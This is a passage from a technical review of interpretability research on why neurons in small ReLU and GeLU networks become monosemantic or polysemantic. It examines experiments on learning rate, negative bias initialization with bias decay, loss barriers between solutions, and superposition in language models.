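Different random starts should mix different pairs of features but produce about the same number of mixed neurons. A start that gave each feature a different strongest neuron would produce none, but choosing one requires knowing the features in advance, which nobody does outside toy experiments. *Incidental polysemanticity* instead proposes copying a mixed neuron after training, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming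 weights and training a bit longer. The hope is that each copy would take over one of the two features.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related operation, splitting neurons in two. Their network had to decide whether any of eight clauses was true, where each clause was true only if all four of its own inputs were on. They trained a network with eight hidden ReLU neurons, split each neuron into two that divided its inputs between them, and continued training. The number of non-zero weights stayed the same. The unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting the inputs at random raised this to 88.7%, and splitting them so that each clause's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

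Eight neurons are enough for this task, since a ReLU neuron with four positive weights and a negative bias can detect one of the eight clauses. Yet the unsplit network had clear weight patterns for only four clauses. Kong and colleagues attribute this to superposition, but it would be explained at least as well if training failed to find the eight-neuron solution. They did not check whether the clauses that shared neurons after training had also shared them at initialization.

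The trained weights may not reveal the cause of the mixing either. Two features that share a neuron by accident point in opposite directions and have a feature capacity of 1/2 each, like the opposite pairs that form when dimensions are scarce. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that polysemantic responses alone don't show what caused the mixing. Unused neurons alongside shared ones would be a hint that the sharing was unnecessary. Recovering more features than there are neurons would establish that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

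### Learning rate and the shape of the curve

The equations describe training as continuous movement downhill, so they don't include the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and can't explain why it matters. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives 64 neurons with two features each. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks of this size that ranged from mostly polysemantic to almost one neuron per feature, depending on the learning rate. Most of their polysemantic neurons responded to most of the features, not just two. Their networks had biases, hidden activation functions and several features per input, but no L1 penalty, so a different mechanism may have produced their polysemantic neurons.

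The model also can't be used to compare activation functions, because its hidden neurons have none. Adding a ReLU to them would prevent the sharing described here. A neuron with weights of 1 and −1 would output zero for the feature with weight −1, and the network would lose that feature. With GeLU, the neuron would output about −0.16, a weak signal that the next layer could amplify. Two features could still share a hidden ReLU neuron if both had positive weights and something else in the input distinguished them. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that context could distinguish features that never occur in the same setting.

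## Toy experiments: learning rate and the kind of neuron learned

Jermyn and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on made-up features and found the clearest evidence that the learning rate affects which neurons a network learns.

### The network and its three tasks

Each input starts as a list f of 512 feature strengths. At the standard density of 1/64, eight of them are above zero on average. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, x = Pf, which are the network's only input. The network then computes

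e = L₁x + b

h = ReLU(e)

y = L₂h

L₁ and L₂ are weight matrices, b holds the biases, and h holds the outputs of 1,024 neurons. The output y has no bias of its own.

In the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, training chooses the feature directions, whereas here P sets them at random and training cannot change them. The design also makes the number of neurons independent of the number of input dimensions. With 1,024 neurons for 512 features, a shortage of neurons can't explain any polysemanticity.

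Jermyn and colleagues set three tasks:

- The feature decoder has to recover f from x. Its loss is ‖f − y‖².
- The re-projector has to output Qf, where Q is another fixed random matrix that compresses the features into 64 numbers. It never has to output a single feature, but identifying the features helps, because a linear map from Pf can capture only about an eighth of the variation in Qf.
- The absolute value calculator receives P(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are two separate lists of features, and has to output |f₁ − f₂| entry by entry. These networks had 2,048 neurons.

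Each training step used thousands of new random inputs, so the networks could not memorise examples, and the expected loss was the same on training inputs as on new ones. Training continued well after the loss had levelled off, and the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero.

### Scoring a neuron

To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues present each feature alone at strength 1 and record the neuron's output. If Fⱼ is the input with only feature j present, the monosemanticity score of neuron i is

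rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ only prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.60 for one feature, 0.15 for another, 0.05 for a third and 0 for the rest. Its score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A neuron that responds equally to all 512 features scores about 0.002.

A neuron counts as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999. For example, if a neuron's main response is 0.60, its responses to the other 511 features must add up to less than about 0.0006. The cut-off is arbitrary, but many neurons in the trained networks score almost exactly 1. For the absolute value task, the score adds a neuron's responses to a feature at strengths 1 and −1, because some neurons in that task respond to negative values.

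In this setting, a neuron needs a negative bias to pass the cut-off. With random directions in 64 dimensions, a neuron with no bias responds to about half of the 512 features, whichever way its weights point. If its weights point along one feature's direction, its largest overlap with the other 511 features is typically about 0.38. The bias has to cancel nearly all of that overlap before the neuron responds to only one feature. Negative biases and high scores are therefore not independent findings.

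The score is also limited because it measures a neuron's response to each feature separately. A neuron with a perfect score may still fire when several other features occur together and their interference adds up.

### The same loss with different neurons

In the main experiment, the networks started with small random biases with a mean of zero and learned the decoder task. Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons and a more negative average bias. According to the paper's text, the final losses were the same, but according to one caption they were slightly lower at higher learning rates. Either way, it is hard to tell from the loss which kind of neurons a network has.

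At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two each, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons, about half of the layer. The remaining four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features.

Such broad responses rule out one simple explanation, that each polysemantic neuron corrects the interference between a particular pair of features. Jermyn and colleagues sorted the neurons by similarity, fixed the outputs of individual neurons and presented several features at once, but could not work out what the most polysemantic networks compute.

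Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, clearly separated from the positive biases of the most polysemantic neurons. A third group had biases near zero and small weights. These neurons contributed little to the output, and their purpose is unknown.

### Unequal frequencies and other tasks

Some real features occur far more often than others, so Jermyn and colleagues repeated the decoder experiment with the density of the i-th feature proportional to i⁻¹·¹, similar to the distribution of word frequencies in a language. This makes the most common feature about 950 times as frequent as the rarest.

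Higher learning rates again produced more monosemantic neurons at the same loss. This time the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the network still learning rare features, each of which added a monosemantic neuron but barely changed the average loss. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have stopped changing.

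In the absolute value task, higher learning rates also led to more monosemantic neurons, but these networks had a lower loss, so more and less monosemantic networks do not always have equal loss. These runs and the reported re-projector runs started from negative biases, so only the decoder runs show the effect of the learning rate from a neutral start.

### What a monosemantic neuron computes

Jermyn and colleagues worked out the algorithm of their most monosemantic decoders. They presented one feature at a time, raised its strength from 0 to 1 and plotted the network's output for that feature. These networks had started from a bias of −1, so some details of the analysis may not apply to networks that started from zero.

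A ReLU neuron's output is a straight line with one kink, where the neuron starts to fire. For a feature with one neuron, the output of the monosemantic part of the network stayed at zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4. It then rose quickly towards the correct value but stayed below it.

For a feature with two neurons, the output had a second kink near 0.8. It was zero for feature strengths below 0.4, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.8, and stayed just below the true strength after that. The second neuron let the network estimate strong features more accurately, so it was not redundant.

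In networks trained at a density of 1/256, the kinks moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6, and the output for strong features came closer to the true value.

The expected interference explains these positions quite well. A neuron whose weights point along a feature's direction receives the feature's strength plus interference, whose standard deviation is about 0.20 at a density of 1/64 and 0.10 at 1/256. The weighted input alone doesn't determine how much of it is interference, so to minimise squared error, the network should output roughly the weighted input multiplied by the probability that the feature is present.

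That probability can be estimated by treating the interference as bell-shaped noise whose spread depends on how many other features happen to be present:

| Weighted input | Chance that the feature is present, density 1/64 | Chance that the feature is present, density 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 82% | over 99% |

The probability is about 5% at the first kink for both densities. At the second kink, it is 82% for the higher density and 93% for the lower one. Below the first kink, an apparent feature is almost certainly interference, and above the second it is probably real. Two ReLU neurons approximate the smooth curve between these levels with straight lines.

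The calculation also explains why the threshold fell only from 0.4 to 0.3 when the typical interference halved. Detecting a rarer feature requires stronger evidence because the feature is less likely to be present. The number of features per input also varies more relative to its average when that average is two instead of eight, so unusually strong interference is more common than expected from the standard deviation.

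### The remaining polysemantic neurons

Even the most monosemantic decoders kept a group of polysemantic neurons. In networks that started from a bias of −1, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases at every learning rate. The size of this group stayed close to the number of input dimensions, with 33 neurons for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128.

These neurons' positive biases keep them mostly on the straight part of ReLU, so their combined effect is nearly linear. Jermyn and colleagues multiplied P by the weights into and out of this group to get a single map from the 512 true features to the 512 outputs. The identity map would return every feature unchanged, but the network has only 64 inputs, so any linear map it computes has rank at most 64. The group's map is about as close to the identity as this limit allows. Its singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions,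 are all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03.

When one feature is present, the group adds between 0.09 and 0.16 of that feature's strength to the correct output. This matches the theoretical average of 64/512 = 0.125 for a map that leaves 64 of 512 dimensions unchanged and removes the rest. The small addition improves the estimate because even a weak reading has some chance of being real, so the best output is slightly above zero where the monosemantic neurons are inactive.

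The researchers could not explain why there were 65 of these neurons and not 64. The missing output bias may be the reason. Positive biases add a constant to every output unless the outgoing weights cancel it, and in the trained networks the remaining constant was below 0.005. A map of rank 64 needs at least 64 neurons with linearly independent outgoing weights, but exactly 64 such neurons can't cancel non-zero biases, while 65 can. This argument fits the counts of 65 and 33, but it leaves one of the 130 neurons unexplained.

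Polysemantic neurons can thus be easy to understand as a group even though each responds to hundreds of features. In these networks, they perform a task that doesn't require separating the features. The same explanation may not hold for networks trained at low learning rates, where polysemantic neurons make up much more of the layer.

### Are there really separate basins?

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in different basins, with no path of equal loss between them. If there were such a path, they argue, training should keep moving along it after the loss levels off, and the number of monosemantic neurons should keep changing. In most long runs, that number settled. It kept changing in the runs with unequal feature frequencies, and they attribute this to the slow learning of rare features.

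This argument is weak because the learning rate fell to zero, which would have stopped the drift even on a perfectly level path. The drift may also depend on large, noisy steps. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022), networks trained with large steps gradually developed sparser features while the loss stayed roughly constant. The low-rate decoders took small steps, each averaged over thousands of inputs, so little would have made them drift.

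A more direct test would be to look for a path between the weights of two trained networks. The simplest path is a straight line, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines the loss barrier as the increase in loss along it. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so researchers often match up the neurons first.

A reader of the team's online summary suggested running this test with a neuron-matching program called git re-basin. The team had considered it but had not tried it, partly because they were unsure how reliably earlier results with the method could be reproduced. One of them preferred to measure how strongly the weights would have to be pulled towards the other solution before the network switched, but the team had not run that test either.

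A low barrier on the straight line between two networks would be strong evidence against separate basins, but a high barrier would be only weak evidence for them. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and its counterpart in another network has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both compute the same function, but halfway along the straight line the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, which roughly triples the neuron's output. A curved path that keeps the product of the weights at 1 leaves the function unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses such symmetries to explain why separately trained solutions are often connected.

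*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how researchers also find curved paths by training two networks from different random starts, then adjusting a path between them to keep the loss along it low. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) examines whether such paths exist between networks that rely on different properties of the input, such as an object's shape or its background. According to the survey *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), curved low-loss paths connect these networks, but straight ones do not. The decoders differ in another way, since they solve the same task with different internal representations, but the result suggests that solutions can be connected even when their methods of computation differ.

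There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. If L₁ and the biases stay fixed, the squared error is a convex function of the output weights L₂, so on a straight line between two settings of L₂ it never exceeds the higher of its two endpoint values. Suppose a network with 2,048 neurons contains a monosemantic and a polysemantic decoder side by side, with the polysemantic half's output weights initially set to zero. Gradually reducing the monosemantic half's output weights to zero while raising the other half's to their full values moves the network from one solution to the other without any barrier.

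With 1,024 neurons, this construction works only if both solutions fit in the network at the same time. A monosemantic decoder needs fewer than 600 neurons for its single-feature responses and its linear map. The path would exist if a polysemantic decoder could shrink to the remaining 400 or so without increasing its loss, but nobody has shown that it can.

Existing theorems don't settle the question for networks of this size. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) proves that the lowest-loss solutions form one connected set once there are at least three neurons, even with a suitably scaled weight penalty. The proof covers only ReLU networks with one input and no biases. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) allows more inputs and proves that the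 barrier between near-optimal solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)), up to a constant, for m neurons and n inputs. With 64 inputs, doubling the number of neurons lowers that bound by only about 1%. The theorem also requires a penalty on the output weights and a type of loss that excludes squared error.

The decoders therefore show that training can end in different kinds of solution, but not that a loss barrier separates them. Whether a barrier exists may not matter much for choosing a learning rate, because a path of constant loss between solutions doesn't help if training doesn't follow it.

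### Why the learning rate might matter

Jermyn and colleagues do not explain why higher learning rates favour monosemantic neurons. Later work on training with large steps suggests two possible mechanisms, both based on the curvature of the loss.

Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, so a higher learning rate rules out more solutions. Neural networks often train close to this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

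*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make biases negative. Each input has one informative entry hidden in random noise, and the network has to report that entry's sign. The neurons share a single bias, which starts at zero. A negative bias helps because it blocks the noise, much as it blocks interference in the decoder.

When the learning rate η is high, the sum of the network's output weights overshoots zero and swings between positive and negative. These swings push the bias down. A lower bias makes the ReLU outputs smaller, which reduces the curvature. The swings die out once the curvature falls below 2/η.

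In a simplified version of these dynamics, Ahn and colleagues prove that the final bias changes abruptly at a critical learning rate. With d inputs, this rate is 8π/d², or about 0.0006 for 200 inputs. Below it, the final bias is within about 1/d² of zero. At a learning rate of 10π/d², the final bias is below −0.087. They compared runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps, so the difference is not just the effect of more training at higher rates. Jermyn and colleagues report no such control, so their low-rate networks may simply have changed less during training.

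The mechanism would explain why the decoders' average bias fell as the learning rate rose. But the proof covers only the early phase of training, with a different loss and a single shared bias. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) followed a two-neuron network through all of training with large steps. On its three-point dataset, the hidden bias eventually returned to zero, so large steps don't always leave a negative bias. The outcome probably depends on whether the task benefits from a threshold.

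The other mechanism concerns how often neurons fire. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on most inputs adds little to the average curvature, even if its weights are large. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), after a network of 2,048 neurons was trained at a learning rate of 0.9, each neuron fired on at most 10% of the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, every neuron remained active. The runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning rate, but the paper also shows theoretically why large steps allow rarely active neurons to have large weights.

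This mechanism would favour monosemantic neurons in the decoder. With eight features present and a threshold of 0.4, a monosemantic neuron fires on about 3.5% of inputs, counting false responses, while a neuron with a positive bias fires on most inputs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a related link between low curvature and rarely active neurons for deep networks, including transformers, in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*.

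A neuron can fire rarely without being monosemantic, however. The neurons that Liang and colleagues studied fired rarely because each had fitted a small part of a noisy dataset, and the network generalised poorly. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that come closer to learning single features. In a small controlled experiment, rarely active neurons with large weights came to fit one group of unusual inputs, all shifted in the same direction. Inputs that contain the same feature also share a direction, so something similar could happen in the decoder.

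Measuring the curvature during training would test both ideas. If the high-rate decoders reach the limit of 2/η just as their biases turn negative, while the low-rate ones stay well below it, the edge of stability is a plausible cause. That limit is for plain gradient descent, so it would need adjusting for the decoders' optimiser, LAMB, which rescales each layer's steps.

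## Toy experiments: starting with negative biases

In the decoder experiments, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases below zero, instead of relying on a high learning rate to push them there during training. Even very low learning rates then produced highly monosemantic networks.

### The procedure

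The biases normally start as small random numbers around zero. The intervention subtracts 1 from each and leaves everything else unchanged. At a density of 1/64, a neuron's weighted input at the start of training is typically about 0.125. With a bias of about −1, almost every pre-activation is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero.

Training then stalls, because a neuron on the flat part of ReLU passes no gradient to its incoming weights and bias. Its outgoing weights don't change either, since their gradients are proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. The network keeps outputting zero for every input, so the expected loss stays at 512 × ε/3, or about 2.67.

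Bias decay gets training started by shrinking each bias by a small fraction of its current value at every step, regardless of the data. If the learning rate is η and the decay rate is γ, a bias that starts at −1 is about −e^(−ηγt) after t steps. Eventually the biases are small enough for the strongest weighted inputs to overcome them. Some neurons then fire, so the gradient is no longer zero and ordinary training begins. Jermyn and colleagues switch the decay off for the last half of the training steps.

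They also tried more elaborate schemes, such as adjusting each bias according to how often its neuron fired, but none worked better. A reader of their online summary suggested finding the largest weighted input at the start and setting the biases just negative enough to cancel it. This would skip most of the period when only decay happens.

### The same loss by a different route

The intervention doesn't change the loss, which is still the squared error of the output. Bias decay also influences training, but it is switched off halfway through, so the final network has to be a minimum of the original loss.

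All the neurons in these networks started with biases near −1, but 65 of them ended training with positive biases because the decoder's linear map requires them. The negative start therefore affects which solution training reaches without ruling out the others.

When biases started out negative, decoders trained at different learning rates had similar numbers of monosemantic neurons, and their loss was about the same as without the intervention or slightly lower. The method also worked when some features were much more frequent than others. In the re-projector task, it produced roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates. However, at the highest learning rate, 0.03, some neurons kept large negative biases and hardly ever fired, even when several features were present.

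*Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose biases all start at the same negative value. Throughout training, only a small share of the neurons fire on any input. The loss also falls as fast as with biases of zero, because the sparser activity allows a higher learning rate.

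The theorem's biases are less extreme. For 1,024 neurons and inputs of length 1, it allows biases as low as about −1.9 standard deviations of the weighted input. At that level, about 3% of the neurons fire on each input, so training can begin without any decay. The theorem also assumes a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training, which is why the activity stays sparse. The decoder's neurons have to change their weights a lot to line up with features, so the theorem doesn't explain why they become monosemantic.

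### How negative the start has to be

To find out how much the starting bias matters, Jermyn and colleagues varied it at five feature densities from 1/16 to 1/256. The boundary was at a starting bias of about −√ε, where ε is the feature density. This is −0.25 at a density of 1/16, −0.125 at 1/64 and −0.0625 at 1/256.

When the biases started below −√ε, 30% to 50% of the neurons became monosemantic. The networks had twice as many neurons as features, so 50% is enough to give every feature its own neuron. When the biases started closer to zero than −√ε, the number of monosemantic neurons fell sharply.

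The square root appears because the average square of a feature's strength is ε/3, so the typical size of a weighted sum of features grows with √ε. At the boundary, the starting bias is about as large as a typical weighted sum. If these sums roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √ε, about one input in six still makes the neuron fire.

The networks therefore don't have to start completely silent. Starting the biases at −1 works because it is safely below the boundary at every density tested, and decay then brings them back into the useful range. The decay formula also suggests why the exact value matters so little below the boundary. A bias takes the same time to shrink from −0.4 to −0.2 whether it started at −0.5 or −1, so a more negative start delays learning without changing how long the bias spends in that range.

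The sweep confirms that the boundary moves with density. The numbers of features and input dimensions stayed the same, so the sweep doesn't show whether the boundary also moves with them.

### Comparison with an L1 penalty

A more common way to make neurons fire rarely is to add an L1 penalty on their outputs to the loss. Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders with penalties of different strengths and compared them with an unpenalised decoder whose biases started negative. The unpenalised decoder was about as monosemantic as the best penalised one, with a similar or slightly lower loss. According to the paper's text, the penalised decoders started with biases around zero, but its list of settings gives an offset of −1 for these runs. If the list is right, the experiment tests the effect of adding a penalty to a negative start.

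The penalty weakens correct responses as well as false ones. Suppose a neuron's output is the network's estimate y of a feature with strength t. The value that minimises (t − y)² + λy is t − λ/2, so every estimate is too low by λ/2. A strong penalty therefore harms performance on the task, while a weak one leaves more neurons polysemantic. Because ReLU has no natural scale, a network can also reduce the penalty just by shrinking its neurons' outputs and enlarging their outgoing weights to match.

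When biases start negative, the decay rate is the setting that needs tuning. Faster decay produces more polysemantic neurons, but slower decay makes training take longer. The two methods can be combined, since one changes the loss and the other changes the initial biases.

### When the biases decay too soon

The decay has to be slow compared with learning, or the biases will return towards zero before the neurons settle on features. This caused problems in two of the experiments.

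In the decoder task, fewer neurons became monosemantic at very low feature densities. A feature with a density of 1/256 appears an eighth as often as one with a density of 1/32, so the network takes longer to learn it. With the same decay rate, the biases had therefore shrunk further by the time the loss began to fall. Jermyn and colleagues tried decay rates from 0.03 down to 0.001 and found that slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons at these densities. They expect even slower decay and longer training to remove the remaining shortfall.

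In the absolute value task, the networks' biases started at −1 with a decay rate of 0.03. These settings had worked for the decoder at every learning rate, but here several networks ended up largely polysemantic. Slower decay and higher learning rates each produced more monosemantic neurons. The researchers think this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range too early. The more monosemantic networks also have a lower loss in this task, so the failure affects performance.

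The method is therefore fragile, as Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge. The right decay rate depends on how quickly a network learns its task, which is hard to know before training. In a toy experiment, one can try several rates and count the monosemantic neurons afterwards, but this is much harder in a network whose features are unknown.

They suggest giving each neuron its own decay rate, or slowing the decay when the other weights are changing slowly. Another option is to replace decay with a term that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training. In preliminary experiments, this produced more monosemantic networks than starting the biases at zero, but the best strength for the pull was still unknown. This method should depend less on timing, but because the pull never stops, it changes what the network is trained to minimise.

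### When too many features are present

Slower decay doesn't help when features are dense. With biases starting at −1, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked at a density of about 1/32, where an average of 16 features are present in 64 input dimensions, and fell as density rose further. Near a density of 1/8, where the average number of features present equals the number of dimensions, the networks switched from representing most features with monosemantic neurons to representing most with polysemantic ones. At a density of about 1/4, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

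A monosemantic neuron needs a higher threshold to block interference when more features are present. The interference has a standard deviation of 0.29 with 16 other features and 0.58 with 64. A threshold of two standard deviations would be 0.58 with 16 other features, which strong features can still pass, but 1.15 with 64, which is above the maximum feature strength of 1.

Jermyn and colleagues relate the change to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. Exact recovery needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to s·log(1/ε), where s is the number of features present. When s is close to the number of dimensions, a network can recover the features only approximately, so it isn't surprising that it uses a different algorithm. The researchers found that the transition between the two algorithms was gradual. As the density increased, polysemantic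 neurons became more numerous and more active, while monosemantic ones became fewer and weaker.

### Wider and narrower networks

Most of these decoders had twice as many neurons as features. To see how much this mattered, Jermyn and colleagues also trained decoders with as few as 16 neurons, starting the biases either around zero or around −1. In both cases, adding neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features. Beyond that, extra neurons barely reduced the loss but increased the number of monosemantic neurons.

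The fraction of monosemantic neurons was highest at one neuron per feature. It might have kept rising in wider networks with more training, because the number of monosemantic neurons in those networks was still increasing after the loss had levelled off. This increase was clearest when the features had unequal frequencies.

A large surplus of neurons doesn't make most of them monosemantic in every task. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the output. In their ReLU networks, about 16% of the active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster. About two thirds of these aligned neurons got more than half of their activity, measured by squared output, from that cluster. One half is a much looser cut-off than the 0.999 used for the decoders.

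With a negative start, many decoder neurons became monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features, which didn't happen with a start around zero. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that, for this task, they can make such networks more monosemantic at no cost to the loss. Their own comparison of the two starts only partly supports this:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with a negative start, compared with a start around zero |
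|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Networks with 256 and 384 neurons had fewer neurons than features, and at those sizes the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse. The claim that monosemanticity doesn't hurt performance therefore holds only for the networks with 128 neurons or fewer.

For the smallest of those networks, equal loss is weak evidence. The outputs of a decoder with 16 neurons lie in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional output space, so it can remove at most about 4% of the loss. Two such decoders could represent the features very differently and still have almost the same loss. With 128 neurons, the limit is about 26%, so a difference between decoders could have a larger effect on the loss.

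The researchers tentatively suggest that monosemantic neurons are the natural solution when a network has enough neurons, and that polysemantic neurons result from a shortage. The results at 256 neurons and above fit this explanation. However, starting with negative biases hurt performance only slightly at every width, so a shortage alone doesn't force all the neurons to be polysemantic.

Adding neurons also increases the computation a network needs. To reduce it, Jermyn and colleagues removed a random selection of connections before training and kept that selection fixed. Even modest amounts of this sparsity raised the loss substantially, and ordinary dense networks did better for the same amount of computation. In a comment on their online summary, they reported preliminary results in which repeatedly removing the smallest weights and adding new connections elsewhere did much better than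 a fixed selection.

### Do real networks have enough neurons?

A commenter on the summary questioned whether the main experiments resemble real networks. The commenter agreed that language contains many sparse features, but expected them to far outnumber the neurons in a transformer's MLP layer. If so, the decoders with 1,024 neurons for 512 features would be the wrong case to study.

One of the researchers replied that real networks probably do have more features than neurons, but that it might be possible to have more neurons than *important* features, especially if the network could skip most neurons for any given input. The researcher added that the narrower decoders had learned some features with monosemantic neurons and others with polysemantic ones, rather than giving one neuron to each of as many features as possible and ignoring the rest. The commenter thought that earlier work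 on feature capacity suggested features would share neurons in this situation, and the researcher said that the question needed more study.

Nobody has a reliable count of the features in a language model. Shi and colleagues consider the question only partly answered, because the count depends on the method used to extract them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, so the commenter's expectation is plausible but unconfirmed.

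The loss function may matter as much as the number of neurons. Linda argues in a forum post that squared error is unusually bad at producing superposition in toy models, and cites earlier work in which several other losses produced it. The decoders were trained with squared error, so the finding that monosemantic neurons reduce performance only slightly in narrow networks may not hold for other losses.

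In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect a difference in language models. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word. In their example, exactly one of four equally likely features is present, and each feature has a different correct next word. The network has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

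If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts the correct word whenever that feature is present. Otherwise it spreads its prediction over three words, so its average loss is (3/4)·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore has the lower loss. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, both arrangements have the same average loss, exactly 1/2.

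Bricken and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who ran the decoder experiments, also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to extracting features from trained models.

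## GeLU and the bias near its minimum

Most modern language models use GeLU or another smooth activation function, so it matters whether a negative starting bias works for these functions as well as for ReLU. Jermyn and colleagues found that GeLU decoders also became highly monosemantic, but only when the starting bias was in a narrow range around −1. ReLU decoders did so from any starting bias below about −√ε.

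### A sharp peak near −1

The experiment used the decoder task at its standard size and feature density. Jermyn and colleagues varied the starting bias and the learning rate while keeping the bias decay rate at 0.03. The fraction of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, slightly to the left of GeLU's minimum at −0.752. The peak moved a little when the learning rate changed.

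They therefore recommend starting the biases at about −1 and making the starting weights small enough that the weighted inputs are small compared with 1. If the weighted inputs were much larger than 1, the bias would hardly affect where on the curve a neuron starts.

Jermyn and colleagues are not sure why this value is preferred. They are not surprised that GeLU has a preferred scale, since rescaling its input changes its shape. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

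The GeLU experiments cover only one task, one density, one width and one decay rate, so they provide less evidence than the ReLU experiments. Comparing ReLU's broad range with GeLU's narrow peak is also not quite fair, because the ReLU sweep at this density used a decay rate of 0.003, a tenth of the rate used for GeLU.

### Slope and curvature

A neuron's bias determines its pre-activation when no feature is present, and the activation function's slope and curvature at that point determine how the neuron responds to small inputs. GeLU's curvature is highest at x = 0, where it is about 0.80, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026).

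The table gives the values at four biases. The last three columns show how much a neuron's output changes when its weighted input goes from zero to 0.2, −0.2 or 2.

| Bias | Output at rest | Slope | Curvature | Change at 0.2 | Change at −0.2 | Change at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.1159 | −0.0841 | 1.954 |
| −0.752 | −0.170 | 0 | 0.431 | 0.0096 | 0.0076 | 1.286 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.242 | −0.0108 | 0.0206 | 1.000 |
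| −1.414 | −0.111 | −0.129 | 0 | −0.0252 | 0.0253 | 0.534 |

### A candidate explanation

These numbers may explain why a GeLU neuron might do well near the minimum. This explanation comes from a calculation using GeLU's formula and has not been published or tested.

Suppose a neuron represents one feature, which adds 2 to its pre-activation, while interference from other features adds 0.2. With a bias of 0, the neuron's response to the feature is about 17 times its response to the interference. With the bias at GeLU's minimum, the ratio is about 133, because the response to the feature falls by a third while the response to the interference falls by more than nine tenths.

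Small interference has little effect here because the slope at the minimum is zero. Near the minimum, the change in output is roughly half the curvature times the square of the input. For an input of 0.2, this is 0.216 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0086. (Using this approximation instead of the exact value gives a ratio of about 149.) Halving the interference therefore cuts its effect to a quarter, whereas with a bias of 0 it cuts the effect roughly in half. A large input moves past the dip to the part of the curve that rises steadily, so the neuron still responds to the feature.

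The advantage is smaller at the density used in the sweep. With eight features present, a feature at full strength is only about five times as large as the typical interference, so a contribution of 2 comes with interference of about 0.4. The ratio is about 30 with the bias at the minimum and 7.5 with a bias of 0. A ReLU neuron with the same bias of −0.752 would block the interference completely, but GeLU has no true threshold and comes closest to one at its minimum.

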